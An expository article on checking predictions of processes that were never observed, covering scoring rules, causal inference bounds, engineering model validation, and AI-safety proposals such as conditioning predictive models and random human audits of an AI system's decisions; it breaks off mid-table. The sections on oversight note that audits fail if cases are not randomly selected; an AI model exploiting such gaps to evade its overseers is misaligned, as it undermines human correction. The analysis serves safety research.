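# Validating a model's predictions of processes that were never observed

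## What it means to predict a process nobody has observed

Validating a predictive model means finding out how much to trust its predictions, usually by comparing them with what happened. For example, a weather service forecasts rain for Tuesday, and an observer records whether it rained. That record is the *ground truth*, the actual outcome or output used to check a prediction.

People also ask AI models questions that have no ground truth yet, or never will. A language model will answer a question about what a committee would decide after a century of reflection, how a patient would have fared on a different drug, or who will govern a country in 2040. Its answer may be worded just like an answer about last year's rainfall. The *target process* is the process whose output someone asks the model to predict, whether or not anyone ever runs it. When that output is missing, a researcher has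 to use a *proxy check*, a test of something observable that gives evidence about the prediction's accuracy.

### Copying a record and predicting a process

Much of machine learning avoids this difficulty because its models learn to reproduce recorded data. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. Language models also start this way. In pre-training, the first phase of their development, they learn to predict how existing documents continue, so the right answer to every training example is already recorded.

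A developer can also set a different target by specifying a process and having the model predict what that process would output. The two targets require the same behaviour as long as somebody has recorded the process and the model can reproduce the recording. They require different behaviour in an example that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives in Arbital's *Against mimicry*.

Christiano considers a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot's arm is slower and needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over in a way that looks nearly identical to the human failure. Under many natural definitions of "best", the robot's best copy of the person's behaviour is to fail every time.

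Suppose the robot fails in a share *f* of its trials and stacks slowly in the rest. The human never stacks slowly, so the two do the same thing only when both fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × *f*. That is largest when *f* is 1, meaning the robot always fails. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is also lowest for a robot that always fails, if it is computed from the robot's behaviour to the human's. Its value for that robot is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. For a robot that ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because slow stacks have probability zero in the human record.

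What the trainer wants is the slow, successful stack, and no demonstration contains one. A better-specified target process would ask for it. Elsewhere in the essay Christiano suggests picturing the user operating the machine by remote control, and a person working through the slow arm would presumably take ten seconds and succeed. So the second target gives the right instruction where the first gives an absurd one. The price is that the trainer no longer has a file of correct answers. (Christiano's own fallback was a different one, to train the system to maximise something, either the outcome or a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour.)

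The blocks process would be easy to observe, since a person could operate the controls for an afternoon while someone recorded the result. Other target processes are harder to observe.

### Idealised, counterfactual and future processes

An *idealised process* is one whose defining conditions nobody meets in practice. Any question about human judgment under ideal conditions is about such a process. For example, one could ask what the members of an ethics committee would conclude about experiments on animals if they could deliberate for a thousand years without tiring, forgetting or making a mistake.

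A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if something that did happen had been different. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the example of a fourth-grader who takes a test after a year on a new arithmetic programme. The effect of the new programme on this child is the difference between that score and the score the same child would have got after a year on the standard programme. Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference is that nobody can observe both responses on the same unit (here, the child), so nobody can observe the effect.

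A future process is one that has not finished yet. If the question is whether a pandemic will kill more than a million people in 2040, the target process is the world, which will determine the answer whether or not anyone asks for a prediction.

Many practical questions mix these kinds and need careful specification. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) discusses forecasts of deaths from COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. Even if both forecasts are sensible, the difference between them may not measure the mandate's effect, because a forecaster may reason that governments impose mandates when the epidemic is bad. That forecaster could predict more deaths with a mandate than without one while firmly believing that masks save lives. The paper's remedy is to ask about a mandate that takes effect immediately, with everything else held equal in the short run. Until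 the target process is specified in that much detail, it is unclear what would count as a correct prediction.

### How the truth can be had

How a prediction can be checked depends less on the kind of process than on whether anyone can observe its output. Sometimes the output becomes available later, and sometimes a researcher can obtain it for some cases by paying to run the process. In other cases it can never be obtained. This grouping differs considerably from the previous one, since some counterfactuals are cheap to settle and others are impossible to settle.

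A language model's behaviour under changed conditions may never have been observed, but it is easy to test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains a model to predict, from a transcript of its own behaviour, whether a claim about how it would have behaved under changed conditions is true. The researchers concede that this prediction is not useful in itself, since one could simply run the model under those conditions. That still takes repeated runs, because a model's answers vary. The researchers used 30 responses to estimate how often a behaviour occurs during evaluation, but only 10 when generating training data.

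*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tests predictions of what would have happened after a different action by resetting a simulator to the same state and running it forward with that action. Repeating the run several times also shows how much of the outcome is due to chance, which limits how well even an ideal predictor could do.

Holland's schoolchild cannot be returned to an earlier state. Holland observes that people feel able to know both outcomes of a light switch, on and off, because they assume that the room does not change between one flick and the next. A simulator restored to an earlier state comes close to satisfying that assumption by construction, but a child who has already learned a year of arithmetic does not. An experimenter cannot measure the effect of a new programme on any one child, but can estimate its average effect over the population by giving some children the new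 programme and others the standard one, with a sound method of assignment, and taking the difference between the group means.

| Question | Target process | Access to ground truth | Checks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a pandemic kill more than a million people in 2040? | Future | Arrives after 2040 | Waiting; until then, proxy checks such as back-tests |
| How would this language model have answered without the second sentence of its prompt? | Counterfactual | For sale, at the price of some computing | Random audit |
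| How much would the new programme raise the average arithmetic score? | Counterfactual | For sale, at the price of a trial | Randomised experiment |
| What would this one child have scored on the other programme? | Counterfactual | Never | Proxy checks only |
| What would the committee conclude after a thousand years without error? | Idealised | Never | Proxy checks only |

The last column follows from the one before it. If a researcher can pay to learn the truth, they can conduct a *random audit*, which means running the target process on randomly drawn cases after the model's predictions are fixed. If the truth will only be known later, the researcher can wait, or meanwhile try a *back-test*, in which the model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. If the truth will never be known, the researcher can still test the model on neighbouring cases that have known answers, and run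 *consistency tests*, which check whether the model's answers to logically related questions can all be right together. Doing well on recorded cases does not show that a model is right about unobserved ones, since, as the survey *World Models* (2026) notes, models that explain the same observations perfectly can still disagree about counterfactuals.

### Marking a forecast, with and without an outcome

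When the outcome does become known, probability forecasts are usually scored with the *Brier score*. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, this is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with each outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Forecasting 0.5 for every event gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens.

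Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.18 where the modern one gives 0.09. He worried that forecasters would study the scoring rule instead of the weather and shade their forecasts to suit it. Under his score, shading a forecast makes the expected score worse. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *p* but states *q*, the expected score in the modern form is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on the stated forecast, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For a forecaster who believes 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 1 raises it to 0.30.

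Brier also showed why a score should be compared with a baseline. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. Forecasting a 0.3 probability of rain every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the forecaster had some skill in telling wet periods from dry ones.

Scoring a forecast usually requires an outcome, but questions about the effects of policies can rarely be settled, and long-range forecasts may go decades without an answer. Karger and colleagues proposed a method that needs no outcome, called reciprocal scoring. They divide forecasters with strong track records into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. In a randomised experiment on questions that did have answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the outcomes, and both did better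 than a control group with no incentive to be accurate. Karger and colleagues then had highly accurate forecasters use the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

The method uses agreement between forecasters as a proxy for accuracy, so it can reward careless answers. In the paper's example, three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize if they agree. They can agree on a careful estimate of 500 million, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero with no work at all. To rule out the low-effort agreements, the method assumes that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that all of them expect hard work to lead to the same answer. Even then, it would not penalize an error that every careful forecaster shares. Here the method relies on such forecasters'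 good record on questions that resolved, which is reasonable evidence but comes from a different set of questions.

### Using predictions of research that nobody carries out

The problem became pressing in AI safety when researchers proposed using such predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the idea. It treats a language model as a predictor of whatever its developers' data collection would pick up from the world, much as one might predict what a camera will show. A prompt then works as a condition, and the model predicts what comes next given that this text exists. If the prompt describes a researcher starting a project and asks for an observation from one year later, the model has to predict the year in between. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to use such prompts to obtain the results of long research efforts that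 nobody had undertaken. One of their examples was to ask what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in 2050.

They acknowledged that it is hard to know which process a model is predicting. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued with an essay explaining that no single solution exists, as a document with that title probably would. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report claiming to present a full solution. The second text is a prediction of a document that *claims* success, and they could not tell whether it was also the model's best attempt at a solution.

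Dates raised a similar doubt. A model that has seen only past text may respond to a request for an article from 2050 by predicting what someone today would write under that date. The authors' best guess was that the models of the time mostly did this. An earlier GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but it did so erratically, and might reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same article dated 2100. Asking instead for a breakthrough made today has the same problem as the mask mandate. A full solution appearing now is so unlikely that the model may infer a strange cause, such as a hostile AI having written it, and predict accordingly.

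The proposal is now history, but parts of the picture behind it have lasted. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that training on pure prediction had kept producing predictors rather than agents with goals of their own, even as models were scaled up substantially. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to today's assistants. They describe an assistant as a predictive model simulating one particular character, but say they are unsure how complete this account is. One reason for caution, given in Anthropic's *persona selection model* summary, is that post-training grew considerably during 2025 and may make models less like simulators of characters.

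In 2025, Hubinger endorsed having AI systems do alignment research themselves instead of predicting what human researchers would have written. People can then check the proofs and repeat the experiments, at least while they can follow the work. He thought they still could at the time. In his view, the hard part of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers comes when people can no longer follow the work and have no way to obtain ground truth.

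## What data about observed cases can establish about unobserved ones

A model's record on observed cases is evidence about an unobserved case only if there is a reason to expect its accuracy to carry over. Data on the observed cases cannot provide that reason alone, and statisticians can explain fairly precisely why. Engineers often have to predict how something will behave before it is built, and they have worked out what else is needed.

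### Models that fit the same data

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on examples set aside at random before training. The score shows how well the model will do, on average, on further examples from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked what else the score can show. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on the set-aside examples. Which one it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

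Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. A standard model divides a population of *N* people into the susceptible (*S*), the infected (*I*) and the recovered. The number infected changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = β(*I*/*N*)*S* − *I*/*D*,

where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so *S* is close to *N* and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore reveal that difference but not the two numbers behind it.

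Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 per day. The counts fit both an illness that lasts one day, with a transmission rate β of 1.1, and one that lasts 20 days, with β at 0.15. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* is β times the duration *D*. For the short illness, *R* is 1.1 and the peak is about 0.4% of the population. For the long one, *R* is 3 and the peak is about 30%, roughly 70 times as high. D'Amour and colleagues also found pairs of fitted curves whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the curve their program returned depended on the value of *D* at which it started searching. The simulated data came from the same equations the program was fitting, so the model had the correct form.

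They found the same thing in real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, and because neighbouring variants tend to occur together, a researcher can often swap one for another without losing accuracy. They built 1,000 such scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants, using a mostly British sample. All 1,000 were about equally accurate for other British participants. Their accuracy varied far more for participants whom the study classed as non-British, and a score's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The standard method of choosing variants was slightly better than random choice in the British sample and no better outside it.

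D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which relying on the wrong feature improves a model's accuracy on the training data. In one case they cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Ink predicted cancer in those photographs, so any accurate network would have learned to use it. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not help, and retraining would only produce another network that relied on ink. Underspecified training instead produces models with different faults, even from identical data.

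That difference suggests an easy check: train several copies of a model from different random starting points and compare their predictions for the unobserved case. The team did this with production-scale neural networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in the random seed had an accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test images, give or take about 0.1 points. In every application, the team found that such arbitrary changes barely affected ordinary accuracy but changed the networks' performance on *stress tests*, which probe a particular behaviour with specially designed inputs.

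If the copies disagree about an unobserved case, the data don't determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a few dozen copies are a small sample of the models that would fit the data, and all of them could have learned to detect ink. The experiments are from 2020, and networks trained on far more varied data may differ less from one another, but the same logic applies to networks of any size.

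### What a trial leaves open

An epidemiologist can resolve this difficulty by measuring how long patients stay infectious. For some counterfactuals, no such measurement exists, and even a perfect experiment of unlimited size would not answer the question.

Suppose researchers give a drug to a random half of a very large group of patients. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. At least two quite different situations would produce that result.

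| | Recover either way | Recover only with the drug | Recover only without it | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug affects nobody | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| The drug cures half and harms half | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A patient who took the drug and recovered would also have recovered without it if the drug affects nobody, but not if it cures half of patients and harms the other half. A model could perfectly predict the recovery rate in both arms of the trial and still imply either outcome for her without the drug, and repeating the trial would not show which is right.

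The trial does narrow the possibilities somewhat. Let *a* be the share of patients who recover either way, *b* the share who recover only with the drug, *c* the share who recover only without it and *d* the share who never recover. The recovery rate with the drug is *p*₁ = *a* + *b*, the rate without it is *p*₀ = *a* + *c*, and the four shares add up to 1. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so one quantity stays free. Since *b* and *c* cannot be negative, *a* is at most the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₀. Since *d* equals 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₀ + *a* and cannot be negative either, *a* is at least *p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1. Hence

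max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1) ≤ *a* ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₀).

Statisticians call these Fréchet bounds, and *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) applies them in this form. If both rates are one half, *a* can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Dividing *a* by *p*₁ gives the chance that a patient who recovered on the drug would have recovered without it. That chance can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the trial does not narrow it at all.

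Other trials are more informative. If 90% recover with the drug and 30% without, *a* must lie between 0.2 and 0.3, so between 22% and 33% of the patients who recovered on the drug would have recovered anyway. But the bounds are often wide in practice, as *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) observes, because random assignment does not restrict how a person's two possible outcomes are related. They are also sharp, which means that tightening them requires further information.

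This matters in court, where a claimant may have to show that an exposure more likely than not caused her illness. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) gives the lower bound on that probability as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the factor by which the exposure multiplies the risk. If the exposure raises the risk by half, the lower bound is one third. The probability could still be above 50%, because the upper bound may be much higher, but the statistics do not show that it is.

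Records from outside the trial can sometimes narrow the bounds. Suppose that patients from the same population choose their own treatment, and 80% of them recover. Then at most 20% of patients would fail to recover whether or not they took the drug. In the example, *p*₁ + *p*₀ is 1, which makes *a* equal to *d*, so at most 20% would recover either way. The drug must therefore cure at least 30% of patients and harm at least another 30%. This rules out the possibility that it affects nobody, even though its average effect in the trial was zero. *Probabilities of Causation* (2022) studies how much observational data of this sort can be expected to improve the bounds.

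Knowing how the drug works can even settle a question that a trial of any size leaves open. If a pharmacologist could establish that the drug never prevents a recovery, *c* would be zero, *a* would equal *p*₀, and the only world left would be the one in which the drug affects nobody.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that the drug example is typical. They start from a division of questions into three layers, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced:

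| Layer | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does this symptom suggest about the disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | My headache went after I took aspirin. Would it have gone anyway? |

A *structural causal model* defines the layers precisely. It is a set of equations that determines each variable from the others and from background factors that nobody observes. Anyone who had all the equations could compute the answer to a question at any layer.

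A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how misleading observed survival rates can be about a drug's effects. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. Only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the rest. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones, so the drug seems to work very well. Yet 25% of patients would survive if everyone had to take it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Among the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived had they received the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues can compute that last figure because they wrote the equations behind the example, but a researcher in the hospital could not get it from an experiment, since those patients are already dead.

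According to the causal hierarchy theorem, data from one layer almost never determine the answers at a higher layer. For almost any structural model, knowing everything people would see does not determine what would happen if they intervened, and knowing the results of every intervention does not determine every counterfactual. "Almost" here means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random would have zero probability of being one.

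If a predictive model has learned only what belongs to the lower layers, neither more data of the same kind nor more computing will make its counterfactual answers trustworthy. Those answers may happen to be right, but the model's good record elsewhere is no reason to believe them. Trustworthy answers require at least partial knowledge of the mechanisms. A diagram of which variables directly affect which is sometimes enough to derive the effect of an experiment that nobody has run. Questions about what would have happened to a particular person usually require more. According to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, these can be answered only from the structural equations or from properties of those equations. An example of such a property is that a drug never prevents a recovery.

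### The extrapolator's circle

If nobody can observe a case, it is unclear how anyone could learn the mechanism at work in it. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the *extrapolator's circle*. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, illustrates it with animal testing. To justify extending a result from rats to humans, a toxicologist has to know that rats and humans are alike in the relevant ways. But a toxicologist who knew that much about how the substance acts in humans would not need to test it on rats.

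Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows how the circle applies to a method from economics. Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise test scores, and raise them more where teachers are better. To predict the effect in a district with weaker teachers, an economist can reweight the experimental results to match the quality of teachers there. This works only if teacher quality makes the same difference to the effect in both places. Checking that could require a class-size experiment in the new district, which would measure the effect there without any extrapolation.

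The assumption can easily be false. In Khosrowi's example, extra tuition in one place helps pupils revise what they learned in class, which makes the programme more effective. In another place, children look down on pupils who need extra tuition, those pupils lose confidence, and the tuition makes the programme less effective. An economist who adjusted for the amount of tuition would correct in the wrong direction.

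Steel argues that partial knowledge of the target can be enough if it concerns the right stage of the process, and he calls this approach *comparative process tracing*. Aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and nobody could ethically run the experiment on people. Toxicologists instead compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase is similar in all of them, but in the second phase mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The toxicologists also found that the poison produced the same kind of mutation in live rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans, without tracing the whole process in humans.

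Khosrowi accepts that this can work when the suspected cause and effect have both already occurred in the target. People had been eating mouldy grain and getting liver cancer, and the question was whether the grain caused the cancer. He calls this *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, nobody has yet carried out the intervention in the target, so there is no trace of how it works there to compare. He argues that the statistics economists prefer cannot then establish that the two populations are similar enough, and suggests that economists also consider qualitative evidence.

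Predicting unobserved processes in social settings faces a further problem, because the intervention may change the mechanism. Steel gives the example, retold by Trott, of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. Then landowners found that they had to harvest quickly to fit in two crops, and that renting a machine was better than hiring their neighbours. Wages fell, and landowners cut back on the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure labour. Even an accurate account of how the village worked before the project would not have described how it worked afterwards.

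### Predictive validation

Engineers routinely extrapolate, and some of their predictions about things nobody has built yet deserve considerable trust. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* and turn the explanation into a procedure they call *predictive validation*.

The procedure applies to models that combine a theory nobody seriously doubts in the setting at hand, such as Newton's laws or the conservation of energy, with less reliable *embedded models* that supply what the theory leaves open. For example, Newton's second law relates the force on a weight to its acceleration but does not specify how hard a given spring pulls. An engineer needs a separate formula for the spring, which will be approximate.

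An engineer can then extrapolate with the whole model while using each embedded model only within the range where it has been tested. For example, nobody has observed how a building of a new design behaves, but the formula for how its steel stretches depends on the strain and temperature at each point in the metal, not on the building's shape. If the calculation shows that no beam will stretch further than samples did in the laboratory, the engineer is extrapolating to a new building while still using the steel formula within its tested range.

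The weaker parts will still be somewhat wrong, so the model needs a term for its own error, and Oliver and colleagues are particular about where it goes. A common practice is to add the error term to the model's output, as the difference between what the model predicts and what an instrument records. For a quantity that someone has measured this is fine. But the quantity of interest is a different one, and knowing the typical error in a bridge's measured sag does not give the error in the stress at one of its bolts. They put the error term inside the embedded model instead. In symbols,

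*R*(*u*, τₘ + ε; *r*) = 0, *y* = *Y*(*u*, τₘ + ε; *r*), *q* = *Q*(*u*, τₘ + ε; *r*).

Here *R* is the reliable theory, *u* is the state of the system, *r* is the conditions, τₘ is the embedded model and ε is its error. The measured quantity *y* and the unmeasured quantity *q* both depend on the same ε. An engineer can therefore measure *y* to learn about ε, then use that knowledge to predict *q*, with the remaining uncertainty about ε included in the prediction.

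Three steps follow:

1. In *calibration*, the engineer uses measurements to estimate the unknown numbers in the embedded models and in their error terms. The result is a probability distribution over those numbers, not a single best value.
2. In *validation*, the engineer checks whether all the measurements, including some that played no part in calibration, are plausible outcomes of the calibrated model. A measurement far out in the tail of the model's predictions counts against it, however small the error may be in absolute terms.
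3. In *predictive assessment*, the engineer asks whether the tests were relevant to this prediction. If *q* depends heavily on some number that none of the measurements depended on, a good fit is no evidence about it. The engineer also checks that each embedded model stays inside its tested range.

Most reports of a model's accuracy stop after validation. Passing validation means only that nobody has yet shown the model to be unfit. Any justification for trusting an extrapolation has to come from the assessment that follows validation.

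### A spring, a weight and a warm damper

Oliver and colleagues try the procedure on a weight attached to a spring and a damper. They predict the greatest speed a weight of mass 5 reaches after release, from only nine noisy position readings for a mass of 1 and nine for a mass of 2. Newton's law is the reliable theory. The embedded models are two simple formulas, in which the spring pulls in proportion to distance and the damper resists in proportion to speed.

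The formula for the damper is wrong because, in the simulated "real" system, the fluid in the damper warms up as it works, which changes the damper's resistance. The paper follows a modeller through three states of knowledge about this.

| What the modeller knows | How the model fits the readings | Conclusion about mass 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes both formulas are accurate | Some readings for mass 1 are wildly improbable under the model | Do not predict |
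| Knows the damper formula is faulty, but not why | Irrelevant to the conclusion | Do not predict |
| Knows the damper formula is faulty, and has noticed that the damper gets warm | All readings for both masses are plausible | Predict, with wide uncertainty |

The modeller who trusts both formulas estimates the stiffness of the spring at about 2.95, close to the true value of 3.0, and gets a curve that passes close to every point. But the readings are so precise that several of them score around one in a million or less on the paper's measure of plausibility, which runs from 0 to 1, so the model has failed on the data used to calibrate it. The errors are small, but the modeller cannot tell how large they would become at a mass of 5.

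A modeller who knows that the damper formula is faulty can let the damper's resistance vary at random and estimate how much variation is needed to account for the readings. With this change, every reading for both masses scores about 0.4 or higher. Oliver and colleagues still refuse to extrapolate if the modeller knows nothing more about the error, because it might be smaller at a mass of 5 or far larger.

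Noticing the warmth changes the verdict, although the equations, error term and readings stay the same. A heavier weight loses energy to the damper more slowly, so the fluid should warm up less and its resistance should vary less. If so, an error term calibrated on a light weight will be more than wide enough for a heavy one. The modeller can check this explanation by calibrating the model separately on each mass. The standard deviation of the resistance falls from about 0.041 for a mass of 1 to 0.023 for a mass of 2, a drop of nearly 44%, as expected. The modeller then predicts the greatest speed for a mass of 5, and the model turns out to have given the true value reasonable probability.

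This is one success on a simulated system whose hidden feature the authors had chosen, so it illustrates the method without showing how often it works. It does show that the same model, with the same fit to the same data, may or may not justify an extrapolation, depending on whether someone can explain its errors and has tested the explanation.

Oliver and colleagues acknowledge a serious limit of the procedure. If the system contains something that nobody has thought of, the model will not represent it. If the available measurements don't depend on it either, all three steps will proceed without revealing a problem, and the prediction will be wrong. The same is true if the "reliable" theory is mistaken. Predictive validation avoids the extrapolator's circle by using trusted outside knowledge, which it cannot check.

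### How near is near enough

Even with a good theory, someone has to decide how far its tested range reaches. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), part of the US National Academies' guidance on complex models, illustrates the difficulty with falling balls. Experimenters time the fall of a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from a tower, at heights up to 60 metres. A model with gravity and air resistance fits the times. They want to predict how long a softball would take to fall 100 metres, but nobody has dropped a softball from any height, or any ball from 100 metres.

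The model describes a ball by its radius and density. On a chart of those two properties, the softball lies inside the triangle formed by the three tested balls, which is some reason to trust the prediction. But the softball also differs from them in ways the chart doesn't show, such as the smoothness of its surface, which affects air resistance. A cautious engineer might use the model only for the three tested balls at heights of 10 to 60 metres, and so not trust it for a softball even at 40 metres, while a bolder one might accept any ball whose radius and density fall inside the triangle.

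The data alone do not determine which unobserved cases are near the observed ones. The National Research Council says that most practitioners think "nearness" to the observations is important, but that defining it rigorously remains an unsolved problem. Whether a softball is near a baseball depends on which properties affect how a ball falls, and the evidence for that comes from the theory of air resistance. Without such a theory, one could draw the chart with other properties, and the softball might lie outside the triangle.

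### What a neural network has in place of a theory

No part of an ordinary neural network is as well established as Newton's law is in the spring example. Training fits all the weights to data, so the network seems to be what Oliver and colleagues call a purely empirical model, in contrast to models built on reliable theory. Instead of such a theory, it has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to generalise in one way where the data would allow several. This bias comes partly from the network's design and the training method.

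There is a strong case against relying on this bias. D'Amour and colleagues found that it also depends on the random seed, and nobody would trust a law of mechanics that changed each time someone derived it. A network also lacks separate parts with known ranges of validity. An engineer can compare the greatest strain in a proposed building with laboratory tests, but has no similar quantity to check when a language model predicts what an ethics committee would conclude after a thousand years. Developers can also usually measure a network's errors more easily than they can explain them, like the modeller who knew that the damper formula was faulty but not why.

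The strongest counterargument is that broad training can substitute for a theory. Epidemiologists narrow down their models with other kinds of data, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet. A language model has to fit case counts, clinical reports and virology textbooks with a single set of weights, so it is much more constrained than a curve fitted to case counts alone. Its training text also contains much of what people know about mechanisms, including the results of experiments. So it may have learned something close to an expert's theory, and may apply it to new conditions as the expert would.

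A defender can add that long processes consist of short steps. A century of deliberation would be made up of arguments and replies, and each might resemble exchanges that people have written down. If a network predicts single replies well, then the rule that each reply depends only on the discussion so far could serve as the reliable theory, with the network as the embedded model. But small errors would accumulate, and after enough steps the discussion might no longer resemble anything on record. The network would then be outside its tested range even when predicting a single reply.

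In some fields, a developer doesn't need to settle the argument, because the network can be put inside an existing theory. Oliver and colleagues allow an embedded model to be a direct interpolation of data, so a network could supply the damper's resistance while Newton's law supplied the rest of the model, provided speeds and temperatures stayed within the range of the training data. The program that runs a language model is itself an exact theory of how the model would have answered a different prompt. There is no comparable theory of human judgment after long reflection, or of politics in 2040.

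The remaining claim is that the network has learned the mechanism for itself. This is a reasonable hypothesis for questions that varied data can help answer. It helps much less with the patient who recovered on the drug, unless something in the training text reveals how the drug works. To be useful, the hypothesis must also be as specific as the one about the warm damper, which predicted how the error would change with the mass, so the modeller could check it on the two masses available. A developer could likewise predict in advance how a network's errors will grow as conditions move away from the training data, and test that prediction on a *held-out regime*, a whole range of conditions excluded from training. If the errors grow faster than the hypothesis allows, the developer has no basis for trusting the network further out.

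## Running the process on a random sample of cases

Some processes, such as asking a person for a considered judgment, are impractical to run every time but feasible to run occasionally. A developer can run such a process on a random sample of cases and compare the results with the model's predictions. This random audit is the strongest check on predictions of an unobserved process, because the checked and unchecked cases come from the same pool. It also doesn't require a theory of why the model should be right about new cases.

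### A human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano describes the arrangement in *Human in counterfactual loop*. He considers a system that trades assets or operates machinery, and makes far more decisions than anyone could review. The system does what it predicts a human would have told it to do, and only rarely asks one. Each decision goes like this:

1. The system needs feedback on a possible action, such as buying an asset.
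2. It predicts what a human overseer would say if consulted.
3. A random draw, with a probability of perhaps 0.001%, determines whether to consult the overseer.
4. Whatever the draw, the system acts on the predicted feedback.
5. If the draw selected this decision, the overseer studies the context and gives a real answer, possibly long after the system has acted. That answer is the ground truth for the prediction.

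In the essay, the random draw comes before the prediction, but the order doesn't matter as long as the predictor cannot tell the result of the draw.

Since consultations are rare, the overseer can spend hours on a decision that the system made in seconds. Christiano notes that a group, or even a democracy, could take the overseer's place. He thinks a very capable predictor might need few consultations, just as someone who has heard a person say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess what that person thinks of a plan to drop them. He still assumes that the consultations really take place, so that the predictor has a concrete experiment to predict. Real consultations also give the developer outcomes to score the predictions against.

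### Why the sample is enough

Suppose the model makes *N* predictions, and let *L*ᵢ be the loss on case *i*. The loss could be a Brier score, or simply 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Every case has a loss, although nobody learns it without running the process. Let *R*ᵢ be 1 if the draw selects case *i* and 0 otherwise, with probability *p* of selection. The developer adds up the losses found in the audits and divides by *pN*:

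*L̂* = (1/*pN*) Σ *R*ᵢ*L*ᵢ.

If the draw is independent of the prediction and of the human's answer, the expected value of *R*ᵢ*L*ᵢ is *pL*ᵢ. The expected value of the whole estimate is therefore

(1/*pN*) Σ *pL*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σ *L*ᵢ,

which is the average loss over all *N* cases, including those that nobody audited. In statistical terms the estimate is unbiased.

This derivation assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even for a network that has learned the wrong feature. It also does not require the audited cases to resemble the others in any particular respect. But the draw must be independent. If the overseer reviews cases that look doubtful, or those that arrive on a quiet afternoon, *R*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ may be correlated and the second step fails.

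An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate when errors are rare. If an overseer audits each of 100,000 predictions with probability 1%, they answer about 1,000 questions. If one prediction in 1,000 is wrong, there are 100 errors in total, and the audits are likely to include about one of them.

| Errors found | Probability | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
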